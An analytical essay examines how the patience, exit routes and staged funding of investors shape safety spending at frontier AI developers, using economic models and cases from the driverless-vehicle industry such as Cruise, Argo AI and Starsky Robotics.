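# How investor patience and corporate exits shape safety investment in AI development

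## Who funds AI development, how they leave, and what counts as safety investment

AI developers usually spend heavily for years before they earn a profit, and outside investors cover the losses. An investor can wait for its return, attach conditions to the next payment, sell its stake or stop paying. Each of these choices changes how much money and time a developer has to make its systems safe, and how much influence its safety staff have over launch dates. These choices matter most for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

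The largest of them plan data centres costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Governments supply little of the money, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, and federal contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024.

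### Kinds of backer

Investor patience is how long a backer will keep funding a developer without the returns or visible progress it hoped for. Temperament matters somewhat, but much depends on where the backer gets its own money.

A venture fund is a partnership that pools money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families to buy stakes in young companies. It has a fixed life, typically ten years with an option to extend by a year or two, and the managers must return cash to their investors by the end. A developer that takes money in the fund's fourth year therefore has about six years to be acquired or go public. In practice the deadline is often earlier, because the managers raise a new fund every few years and want a success to show prospective investors.

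A corporate parent owns all or most of the developer and pays for it out of another business. Alphabet does this for both Google DeepMind and Waymo, which runs robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver). A parent has no contractual deadline to leave and usually no contractual duty to stay, so how long it keeps funding the developer depends on the health of the main business and the opinion of a few executives. A parent's wealth is a poor guide to its patience. Axios' *The automaker path to autonomous cars has changed* (October 2022) listed General Motors' Cruise among the driverless car developers with wealthy backers, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 26 months later.

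A strategic investor buys a minority stake partly to help its own business, for instance by gaining a customer or a supplier. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest backers, and Google reportedly holds about 14 percent, according to The State of AI. Both also compete with Anthropic. Such an investor will wait for as long as the stake serves its main business. It may hold the stake long after a purely financial investor would have sold, but its patience may also end abruptly when its strategy changes.

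Sovereign funds invest a state's savings. They have no partners to repay on a set date, so they can in principle wait decades for a return, although a fall in the oil price or a change of government may shorten that wait. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both bought into Anthropic in 2025.

Public shareholders can leave on any trading day by selling their shares to someone else. The sale takes no cash out of the company, but it lowers the share price, so the next issue of shares raises less and employees who hold shares become poorer. Executives care about both effects and face questions about them every quarter. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, too recently to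 test the prediction. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and this might soften the pressure.

The funding hazard is the chance per year that backers stop paying before the product earns money. At a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, a developer has about a 59 percent chance of staying funded for five more years. Backers sometimes build the hazard into the contract by splitting an investment into tranches and paying each one only when the developer meets a stated condition.

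### Exits

An exit happens when an owner or investor ends its involvement in a developer, through a sale, closure, stock market listing or withdrawal of funding. These exits affect the developer very differently. A listing lets early investors sell their shares while the company continues, often with more money than before, whereas after a closure the staff disperse.

Licence-and-hire deals are harder to classify. In these deals, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. The start-up still legally exists, but most of what its backers paid for has gone to the large company. Consolidation is the decline in the number of independent developers as sales, mergers and closures accumulate.

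### Safety investment and caution

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or severity of harm. Caution means observable restraint: testing before release, expanding slowly, disclosing incidents in full and stopping after a failure. The two are distinct because a developer can ignore the large safety team it employs, or be cautious with hardly any safety budget by staying small.

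A common yardstick for vehicles is the driverless mile, a mile driven on public roads with no human in the vehicle responsible for driving. AI has no equivalent unit, so outsiders rely more on documents. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Another is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards must precede the training or release of stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Developers promise caution in these policies, but only their later conduct can show whether they meant it.

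### Why safety spending is hard to measure

Developers rarely report how much they spend on safety. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

Anthropic has estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The economist Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the figure relies on best-effort labels, and that the company manages its computing as a single pool and does not assess it workload by workload. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor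 the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That seems right for the total, but an inspector can count chips far more easily than establish what researchers used them for. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor figures of this kind.

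Safety work also overlaps with product quality. A car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is both safer and closer to sale, so an accountant could book the engineer's salary as either safety or product spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026) met the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing make AI models more capable. They decided that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect measure and chose to err towards counting doubtful work as capability work, partly because a company facing a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects.

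Gan's model gives some idea of how much this overlap matters. In it, a regulator must fix the shares of computing for safety research, capability research and customers before learning how safety research works. If safety work does nothing for capability, choosing without this knowledge raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline budget. If safety work also advances capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points. The risk figures are assumptions, so neither number means much alone, but the gap between them is large.

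Delaying a release also costs money that appears in no budget. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing, its accounts will include the testers' pay, but not the sales it missed or the customers it lost to a rival. Gan notes that Anthropic, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, reports having delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Accounts would also omit the delay in Gan's baseline, where moving one percentage point of computing out of capability research postpones the end of an assumed 18-month surge in capability by 0.11 months, or about three days.

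The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Cruise cost General Motors $1.3 billion in 2024, while its robotaxi service remained suspended after an accident. That figure combines the cost of waiting with the cost of everything else Cruise did.

### The driverless vehicle shakeout

The table lists eight exits between 2020 and 2024. DW's *Autonomous cars sector struggles to stay on course* (2020) covers Starsky, Zoox and Uber's unit, Axios covers Argo AI, and Mathews covers Cruise. Other details come from company announcements and press coverage from the time. The sums are approximate, and where total spending is unknown, the table gives the nearest available figure.

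| Developer | Main backer | Approximate sum | Date and form of exit | Destination of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky Robotics (trucks) | Venture funds | $20 million raised | Early 2020, closure | No buyer for the business as a whole |
| Zoox | Venture funds | $1 billion raised | June 2020, sale at about half its valuation of two years earlier | Amazon |
| Advanced Technologies Group | Uber | At least hundreds of millions of dollars spent | December 2020, sale agreed for $4 billion | Aurora, in which Uber agreed to invest $400 million |
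| Level 5 | Lyft | Total unknown; Lyft expected the sale to save $100 million a year | April 2021, sale agreed for $550 million | Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | $3.6 billion pledged, partly in kind | October 2022, withdrawal of funding and closure | Staff and technology split between Ford and Volkswagen |
| Embark (trucks) | Venture funds, then public shareholders | Several hundred million dollars raised | 2023, sale for about $71 million | Applied Intuition, a software supplier |
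| TuSimple (trucks) | Venture and strategic investors, then public shareholders | More than $1 billion raised | December 2023, closure of US operations; delisting in early 2024 | Kept by the company, which turned to animation and video games |
| Cruise | General Motors | More than $10 billion spent | December 2024, withdrawal of robotaxi funding | Technical staff moved into General Motors |

### How far the comparison with vehicles holds

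Driverless vehicles resemble general-purpose AI in several ways that matter to investors. Developers train much of the software on data instead of writing it rule by rule, so nobody can check it just by reading it, and rare situations keep causing new failures. Losses also come long before revenue. Investors spent $75 billion on the technology from 2010 to October 2022, according to the consulting firm AlixPartners, cited by Axios. The technology also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, such as other road users.

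The comparison with driverless cars is weaker when it comes to detecting and stopping harm. A crash happens at one place and time, and anyone with the records can calculate the crash rate per driverless mile. A road regulator can then withdraw the developer's permit. Harm from a general-purpose model may be spread thinly over many people or appear months later. Bengio and colleagues also note that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them at once. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no authority can recall the copies.

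The finances differ too. Cruise had little revenue when General Motors left, whereas Anthropic states in the filing Gan cites that demand for its computing has historically exceeded capacity. Paying customers should lower the funding hazard, but they also make each month of delay more expensive.

This evidence is probably biased. A robotaxi that crashes often is hard to sell, but people pay for chatbots that make mistakes, so evidence from vehicles may exaggerate how far commercial interest alone makes a developer cautious. Even without that bias, conclusions about AI companies drawn from vehicle companies deserve less confidence than direct observations of AI companies would.

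### Market failures and the shortage of direct studies

Economists call it a market failure when a product's price leaves out part of its cost to society. Bengio and colleagues see several reasons to expect one in AI. Many potential harms fall on third parties, such as people whose intimate images are generated without their consent. Companies have less reason to pay for preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The law may not correct this, because responsibility is divided between the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it and the users, and courts may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice. This account leaves out the developer's backers, who can strengthen or relieve the same pressures.

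The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) argued that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, the cost of serving one more customer is low and large networks of users attract still more users. It gave the example of early commercial aviation, where some airlines with thin margins skimped on safety procedures. It also offered the counterargument that an unsafe release can damage a company's reputation, which over a long enough period might outweigh the pressure to hurry. A backer's patience affects which consideration matters more, since only a company that expects to be around later has much reason to protect its reputation. But the report conceded that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking", so its argument rested on theory and comparisons with other industries.

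Nearly two years later that is still mostly true. Some of the new work is theoretical, including Gan's paper and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). The latter models how an AI provider and the firms that use its model each invest in safety. It makes the convenient assumption that more safety investment never makes the model less useful, which removes one of the trade-offs that a real developer may face.

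Other work counts what outsiders can see. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic, and warned that posts and papers are not comparable units. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades AI companies largely on public documents and a questionnaire. Only five of nine companies completed the questionnaire in the round described in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026).

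Anthropic's self-reported figure for a single week is the closest thing to a direct measurement. None of this work follows safety spending at several companies over several years, or compares it before and after a change of backer. The data for such studies may not be hard to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track the number of their researchers, the distribution of their computing and the share of spending that goes to capital, and rates all of these as relatively straightforward. It also suggests that governments could collect the computing and capital figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but would show little about what happened at one developer after an investor left.

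## How an investor's time horizon changes the choice between safety and speed

There are few direct studies, so the argument about investor patience rests mostly on theory. A small model is enough to illustrate the main forces, though its numbers are invented and it leaves out a good deal.

### An illustrative model

Suppose a developer could launch a product today, but each extra year of safety work would make an accident less likely. After a delay of d years, the probability of an accident is

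p = p0 · exp(−k·d)

Here p0 is the probability of an accident if the developer launches at once, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it. With k = 1, a year of work removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The launch is worth V to the developer, and an accident would cost the developer ℓ in damages, repairs and lost customers. ℓ excludes harm to other people that costs the developer nothing.

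Delay also shrinks the value of the launch at a yearly rate ρ = r + h + c, where r is the interest rate, h is the funding hazard and c is the rate at which rivals take the market. If r is 5 percent, h is 3 percent and c is 2 percent, ρ is 10 percent. If h rises to 25 percent and c to 20 percent while r stays the same, ρ is 50 percent. A patient backer lowers h. The model holds c fixed, although real rivals would respond to one another's launch dates.

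Seen from today, a launch after d years is worth exp(−ρ·d) · (V − pℓ). Waiting a little longer costs ρ(V − pℓ) a year, because the net value of the launch arrives later. It saves kpℓ a year, because an accident becomes less likely. The developer should wait while the saving exceeds the cost and launch when they are equal, which happens at

p* = ρV / ((k + ρ)ℓ)

The matching delay is ln(p0/p*)/k. If p* comes out above p0, the developer already finds today's risk acceptable and launches at once.

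The table uses V = 10, k = 1 and p0 = 0.3, with money in billions of dollars.

| Developer | ρ | ℓ | Accident probability at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.1 | 20 | 4.5% | 1.9 years |
| Impatient | 0.5 | 20 | 16.7% | 0.6 years |
| Patient, with less to lose | 0.1 | 10 | 9.1% | 1.2 years |
| Impatient, with less to lose | 0.5 | 10 | 30% | None |

Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly quadruples the risk that the developer accepts. Halving ℓ doubles it. Doubling V also doubles it, so a developer will take bigger risks with a more valuable product. In the last row the formula gives 33 percent, which is above the starting risk, so the developer does no further safety work.

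The result also depends heavily on k, the speed of safety work, because waiting adds little safety if developers don't know how to use the time. At k = 0.2, which is slow, the patient developer waits 2.9 years and still launches at 16.7 percent, while the impatient one launches immediately.

Developers of both cars and AI learn about some dangers only by releasing a product, perhaps to a few users or on a few streets. A small early launch may therefore be the cautious choice, but the model cannot show this because it has only one launch.

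### Harm beyond what the developer can pay

The rows where ℓ is 10 can represent a company that could cause 20 of harm but owns only 10, so others would bear any damage beyond its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

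Taking too little care with the plant is a separate mistake from building a plant that should not exist, and the utility may make either or both. Shavell showed that a company liable for every accident it causes will take more care the more it owns, and none if it owns little enough. Similarly, in the illustration with ρ at 0.1, a developer with less than about $3 billion to lose launches immediately.

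The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing. Even a company that could not pay for all the harm may then find proper care worthwhile. But a court must decide what proper care would have been, which may be very hard for a new kind of AI model.

Exits can change ℓ as well as ρ. When Amazon bought Zoox, the robotaxi developer gained an owner with far more to lose than a venture-backed start-up. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because company law usually protects a parent from its subsidiary's debts, and the parent may mainly be risking its reputation. One remedy Shavell lists is making owners liable for their companies' accidents, which would help most where the owner can control what the company does.

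In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) assessed whether frontier AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay a $20 billion liability. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because their investors might have provided the money or might have pulled out. These judgements rest on company finances from mid-2025 or earlier, and Trout warns that the start-ups' positions are volatile.

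Trout had previously treated limited liability as the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude otherwise. Trout argues, partly from intuition, that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, start-ups' fear of running out of money, and managers who stay only a few years. If that is right, ρ matters more than ℓ in the illustration. This seems plausible for accidents on the scale of those sums. However, Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and a catastrophe could cost far more, so limited liability may matter even to the largest developers for the worst accidents.

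Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders. A company that sells an unreliable product loses sales, so it bears part of the harm to customers even without a lawsuit. Rare disasters that strike outsiders don't reduce sales until they happen. A survey of machine learning researchers that Trout cites offers some support, though it measured researchers' opinions rather than company spending. About 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research, but fewer answered "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday faults such as biased decisions.

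### Insurance as a remedy

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents only, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. The law would bar each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Such insurance could help correct for managers' short horizons as well as companies' limited assets. A manager who expects to leave in three years may not care about an accident ten years away, but still has to pay this year's premium. A joint insurer could also fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, because rivals would copy the results.

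Compulsory insurance only works if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. Suppose the developer with assets of 10 must insure against the full loss of 20. If the premium depends on the accident probability, the developer again faces the whole cost and chooses a risk of 4.5 percent. If the premium is flat, an accident costs the developer nothing more, so it launches at once with a risk of 30 percent, compared with the 9.1 percent it would have chosen without insurance. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. Once insured, it may decide that frequent inspections and better training are not worth the money.

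A law could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may shut out companies that ought to operate. The earlier paper's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay for the expected losses but still fail to meet a $2 million asset requirement.

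AI looks difficult to insure because outsiders struggle to find out what developers do about safety. Trout answers that, besides setting prices, an insurer can audit developers, impose its own safety rules or refuse cover, but expects this to guarantee only a minimum level of safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could presumably gain from such a law.

### Why shareholders can shorten a manager's horizon

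A company with plenty of money may still behave impatiently. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains how this can happen even when shareholders make no mistakes.

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Shareholders see only the total, so they reasonably take high earnings this year as a sign of high earnings later. The manager can raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that shareholders cannot see. The manager skips the least profitable ones first, so each extra dollar of current earnings reduces next year's earnings by more than the last. The manager also cares about today's share price, with a weight π between 0 and 1. A high π might reflect a likely takeover or a need to issue new shares soon.

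Now consider one more dollar of current earnings. It is worth a dollar in itself. If shareholders expect a fraction α of it to recur every year, it also adds α/r to the share price. The manager therefore keeps cutting until the next dollar would cost the company, a year later,

(1 + r)/(1 − π) · (1 + πα/r)

When π is zero, this equals 1 + r, and the manager makes every investment that earns more than the interest rate. If r is 10 percent, π is 0.1 and α is 0.2 (again invented numbers), the expression is about 1.47, so the manager rejects any hidden investment that returns less than 47 percent.

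Shareholders expect managers to cut spending to raise current earnings, so they discount the earnings a company reports. A manager who stopped cutting would report lower earnings and still face the same discount, making the company look weaker than it is. Managers and shareholders would both prefer an arrangement without these cuts, but neither can bring it about alone.

Stein's paper is not about safety, so applying it here is an inference. Safety work looks vulnerable to short-term pressure because it rarely has its own line in the accounts and its benefits appear late, if anyone notices them at all. A large new data centre is less vulnerable, since shareholders can see it. Delaying a launch is harder to classify, because shareholders can't see the delay until the company has announced a launch date, after which it is very visible.

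The pressure should be weaker at start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. Stein repeats a joke among analysts that they ignore a high-tech start-up's earnings until it makes a profit. If the pressure does depend on how informative earnings are, an AI developer may feel more of it as its revenue becomes a better guide to its prospects, which is also when it has the most money for safety.

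Stein's model has mixed implications for corporate parents. A rich parent spares its research unit from raising money, which lowers π. But shareholders in a mature business watch its earnings closely, which raises α, and the unit's losses reduce those earnings. General Motors and Cruise seem to fit this description. Stein's own example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that bought stakes in young technology firms. Until 1985 it could leave those firms' losses out of its reported earnings. Accounting rules then changed to require including them, and its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. This is one company without a comparison group, so the timing may be a coincidence.

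Stein is responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who took the opposite view. Jensen thought that managers neglect the future when they care too little about the share price, and that pressure from shareholders stops them wasting money. He cited evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment. Stein replies that prices would also rise if managers were short-sighted, because managers who approve only projects that return more than 47 percent would announce only very profitable ones.

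Shareholders also don't have to hold a share for long to reward long-term investment. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, a trader can profit as soon as the price reflects the investment, years before it pays off. Short holding periods may still do damage if they make prices swing for reasons unrelated to the business, because this could raise the company's cost of capital (r in the illustration).

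*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites some direct evidence of short-sightedness from a survey in which most financial executives said they would give up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. Neither the paper nor the survey measured safety.

### Tolerance for early failure

Manso adds an analysis of how a backer should treat failure. In the model, a worker, manager or entrepreneur makes two attempts at a task, each of which succeeds or fails. They can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or make no effort. The backer sees only the results.

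Suppose a familiar method works half the time. A new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80 percent of the time, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 40 percent. Someone who uses the familiar method twice can expect 1 success. Someone who tries the new method first, then repeats it if it succeeds or switches to the familiar method if it fails, can expect 1.02. Trying the new method first is slightly better over two attempts, although it is more likely to fail on the first.

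An ordinary bonus for success will therefore backfire, because paying for success on the first attempt gives the entrepreneur a reason to choose the familiar method. Manso's best contract for encouraging the new method pays nothing for early success, but it pays for two successes in a row or for a success after a failure. The contract may even pay for an early failure if the new method is especially likely to fail at first.

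A contract meant to encourage experimentation has to cover both attempts. A backer who offers only one period at a time will pay more for experimentation, or cannot get it at all. The threat of cutting off funding discourages laziness, but it also pushes the entrepreneur towards the familiar method.

Experiments and company data give this some support. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) reports a laboratory test in which people whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measures how willing venture funds were to keep investing in companies that were doing badly, and finds that companies with more tolerant backers were more innovative by the time they went public.

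Applying the argument about innovation to safety is again an inference, and backers' tolerance for failure could make a developer more or less safe. A new method of testing AI models may produce nothing for a year, so a developer whose backers punish a bad year will stick with the tests it already has. But a risky launch is also an experiment, and backers who tolerate failure may encourage that too. In Manso's model, a failure costs the backer money and hurts nobody else, but a failed robotaxi experiment might kill a pedestrian, so forgiving a crash is quite different from forgiving a missed deadline.

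Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that tolerating early failure also costs the investor money, because an investor who promises to continue gives up the right to abandon a bad project. For example, a project might need $1 million for a first trial, which has a 10 percent chance of success, and $10 million more to finish. The finished product would be worth $25 million on average if the trial succeeded, but only $2 million if it failed. Ignoring interest, an investor who can stop after a failed trial expects to gain $0.5 million, while one who has promised to continue expects to lose $6.7 million.

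The most uncertain projects may therefore be able to raise money only from investors who are quick to withdraw. If that holds for AI, developers working on the least understood technology could run the highest risk of losing their funding, even though extra time for safety work would be most useful to them.

### Patience and caution

Patience lowers ρ, but it says nothing about whether a backer cares what happens to outsiders. Suppose that an accident would do 200 of harm in total, of which the developer bears 20. A patient developer that counted all of it would wait 4.2 years and launch at a risk of about 0.45 percent. One that counts only its own losses waits 1.9 years and launches at 4.5 percent. More patience could close this gap only if ρ fell below 1 percent a year, which is less than most investors could earn from a government bond. (The comparison is a little unfair to the developer,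 since customers may gain more from the launch than they pay for it, and that would justify a shorter wait.)

A patient backer may also fund a reckless project that an impatient one would not. With ℓ at 20, the right to develop and launch the product is worth about 7.5 to the patient backer and 5.0 to the impatient one. If development costs 6, the patient backer pays for it, and the public faces a 4.5 percent risk of an accident. The impatient backer refuses, so there is no risk. Patience makes the product safer but also causes it to be built, and Shavell treated these decisions about safety and production separately. Patience can also keep a product in use, as when a wealthy parent company could fund a robotaxi fleet through a series of crashes that would have driven other investors away.

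The argument so far assumes that the developer cannot influence the funding hazard, h. If backers leave because of accidents, the effect reverses, because caution then lowers h. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt from poor profits or from the cost of an accident. If poor profits are the main threat, the company takes even less care than limited liability alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. If accidents are the main threat, it may take more care than is efficient, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners all their future profits.

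In the illustration, the developer is more careful if its backers would leave after an accident. The chance that they leave for their own reasons is still part of ρ, but the chance that an accident drives them out counts toward the cost of an accident, ℓ, because the developer can reduce that chance. Suppose an accident would cost 10 directly, and the developer also has an existing business worth 10 that would collapse without its backers. If they would stay after an accident, ℓ is 10, and with ρ at 0.1 the developer launches when the risk of an accident is 9.1 percent. If they would certainly leave, ℓ is 20, and the developer waits another 0.7 years, until the risk is 4.5 percent.

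The best backer for safety would then be patient about missed deadlines and unforgiving about accidents. AI start-ups probably don't have many such backers. Trout thinks most of these start-ups fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear an accident. If so, financial pressure would make them less careful. Cruise may be closer to the opposite case. General Motors cut its funding while its robotaxis were still suspended after an accident, although the cost of the project was also a reason to stop.

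Investors who leave after accidents can only react to the ones they hear about. The threat of their leaving makes a developer careful, but it also gives the developer a reason to hide or play down accidents. So the threat probably works best where the developer cannot control what its investors learn.

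## Money released on milestones and demonstrations

Investors usually fund an unproven developer in stages, and decide whether to fund each stage based on what they can see at the time. This gives the developer a reason to work on whatever investors will see.

Staged financing takes several forms. A venture-backed start-up sells shares in rounds, often a year or two apart, and nobody has to buy in the next one. A large investor may instead commit the whole sum at the start but pay it in tranches. A corporate parent sets a yearly budget and can cut it. In every case the backer can stop after bad news. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argued that the most uncertain projects may not attract money on any other terms. Staging also limits how much founders can spend on a project they are too fond of to abandon.

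Investors need evidence of progress before they release more money. A driverless vehicle developer can offer a test ride, a count of miles driven, a launch date or the average distance between disengagements, when a human operator has to take over from the software. Investors can check these fairly easily, but learn little from them about the chance of a rare fatal crash. Malhar Patel of the software supplier Applied Intuition says in 8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat* that basically every university can demonstrate a self-driving car, and that the hard part is making one work consistently. 8VC is a venture investor, so at least some investors have heard this warning, though they can't tell from it which developer's demonstration to trust.

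Disengagement figures can reward carelessness. An operator who takes over at the first hint of trouble makes the road safer but worsens the company's figure, so a company whose next funding round depends on that figure has a reason to let its operators wait. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) covers a study in which Robbie Miller, a former manager in Uber's driverless unit, also alleges that companies define disengagements so narrowly that thousands of safety-related ones go uncounted.

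### How measured work displaces unmeasured work

Holmström and Milgrom set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. If the employer pays for those results, the employee works more on the measured tasks, partly at the expense of the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect what the tests leave out.

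The same thing can happen between an investor and a developer, although this extends a theory about employees. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 engineer-months to divide between features, which investors can see, and safety work, which they can't. Each month on features brings in $100,000 of later sales. The first month on safety saves the developer $300,000 in expected accident costs, and the saving falls steadily to nothing by the hundredth month. The developer will do 67 months of safety work, the point at which one more month would save only $100,000.

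Now an investor offers $20 million if it likes what it sees, and each month spent on features raises the chance of payment by half a percentage point. This raises the value of a month on features to $200,000, so the developer stops safety work after 33 months. If the offer is $40 million, the developer does no safety work.

The investor in this example does not oppose safety. It could restore the original 67 months by paying an extra $100,000 for each month of safety work, but it would have to trust the developer's report of how many months that was. In Stein's model managers cut hidden spending, but here the total budget stays the same and the engineers move to another task, so an outsider reading the accounts would not see the change.

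Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the measurable tasks, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They also concluded that an employer can split the work into separate jobs, with strong rewards for the measurable tasks and flat pay for the rest. A developer could therefore pay its safety staff salaries that do not depend on launch dates. That would help less at a company that will run out of money if it launches late, because the safety staff would lose their jobs along with everyone else.

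### Starsky Robotics

Starsky's trucks drove themselves on highways, and a person steered them by remote control on the local roads at either end. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, its co-founder and chief executive, announced in March 2020 that the company was closing and explained at length what had gone wrong. According to passages quoted in *Starsky Robotics Shuts Down, CEO Says Self-driving Industry Is Losing Steam* (Posky, 2020), Starsky worked almost entirely on safety engineering from September 2017 to June 2019. Its engineers documented the system and built a safety backup. Then they tested the system until it failed, fixed the fault and tested it again.

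At the end of this period, a Starsky truck with nobody on board drove 9.4 miles on a public highway in Florida, reaching 55 miles an hour. FreightWaves' *Mass layoffs reported after Starsky Robotics fails to find buyer, investors* reports that a remote operator handled about two-tenths of a mile of the trip. Five months later, a $20 million funding round fell apart. Crowe (2020), in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*, recounts that Starsky sent most of its employees home. Its cash ran out at the end of January.

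Seltz-Axmacher thought that investors gave Starsky no credit for its safety work because they could not see it. In FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure*, he says that investors expect founders to lie, so they had no reason to believe that the unmanned trip carried only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. Competitors impressed investors with trucks that could sometimes decide to change lanes, although he estimated that making this reliable would take 10 to 1,000 times more work. Starsky also struggled to interest the press in safety. When it published a technical account of its approach to safety in December 2018 and offered the story to a reporter, the resulting article was mostly about remote driving.

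Whether a truck has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on a trip, it will almost certainly finish the trip safely. An investor who thought either risk equally likely for Starsky's truck before watching its trip would still think so afterward. After nearly two years of safety engineering, Starsky gave a demonstration that a far less careful company could have matched. An investor might have been able to tell the two companies apart from Starsky's documents, but only with the expertise to assess them.

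Other explanations for the failed round are at least as plausible. Starsky meant to run a trucking business as well as develop the technology, and Seltz-Axmacher admitted learning too late that venture funds would rather own a $1 billion business with a 90 percent margin than a $5 billion one with a 50 percent margin. In Overdrive's *‘Venture capital is a little fickle’*, Paul Schlegel, who ran the trucking operation, said that investors disliked a company with so many physical assets and wanted to fund engineers whose idea they could sell on. By then, freight rates had fallen and the fleet was losing money. Schlegel also said that the round collapsed when one investor pulled out at the last minute. If so, Starsky nearly got its money, and a theory about investors in general depends heavily on one investor's decision.

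The market was also cooling. Investment in "mobility" companies fell about 43 percent in 2019, to $33.5 billion, according to figures from the research company PitchBook cited by Posky. The category includes scooters and electric vehicles, so the total is only a rough guide. Seltz-Axmacher mainly blamed timing, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, and mentioned a trucking recession and that year's disappointing stock market listings. Some rivals had raised much more, including about $298 million at TuSimple and $200 million at Plus.ai. But they had raised it over several rounds, so these totals don't show who could still raise money in late 2019.

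As a founder still trying to sell Starsky's patents, Seltz-Axmacher had an interest in saying that investors had overlooked the company's greatest strength. He is more believable because he accepted some of the blame. But Starsky had raised $16.5 million in March 2018, six months into the safety work, so that work did not put off every investor. The investors in that round may have been paying for the unmanned trip that was supposed to follow.

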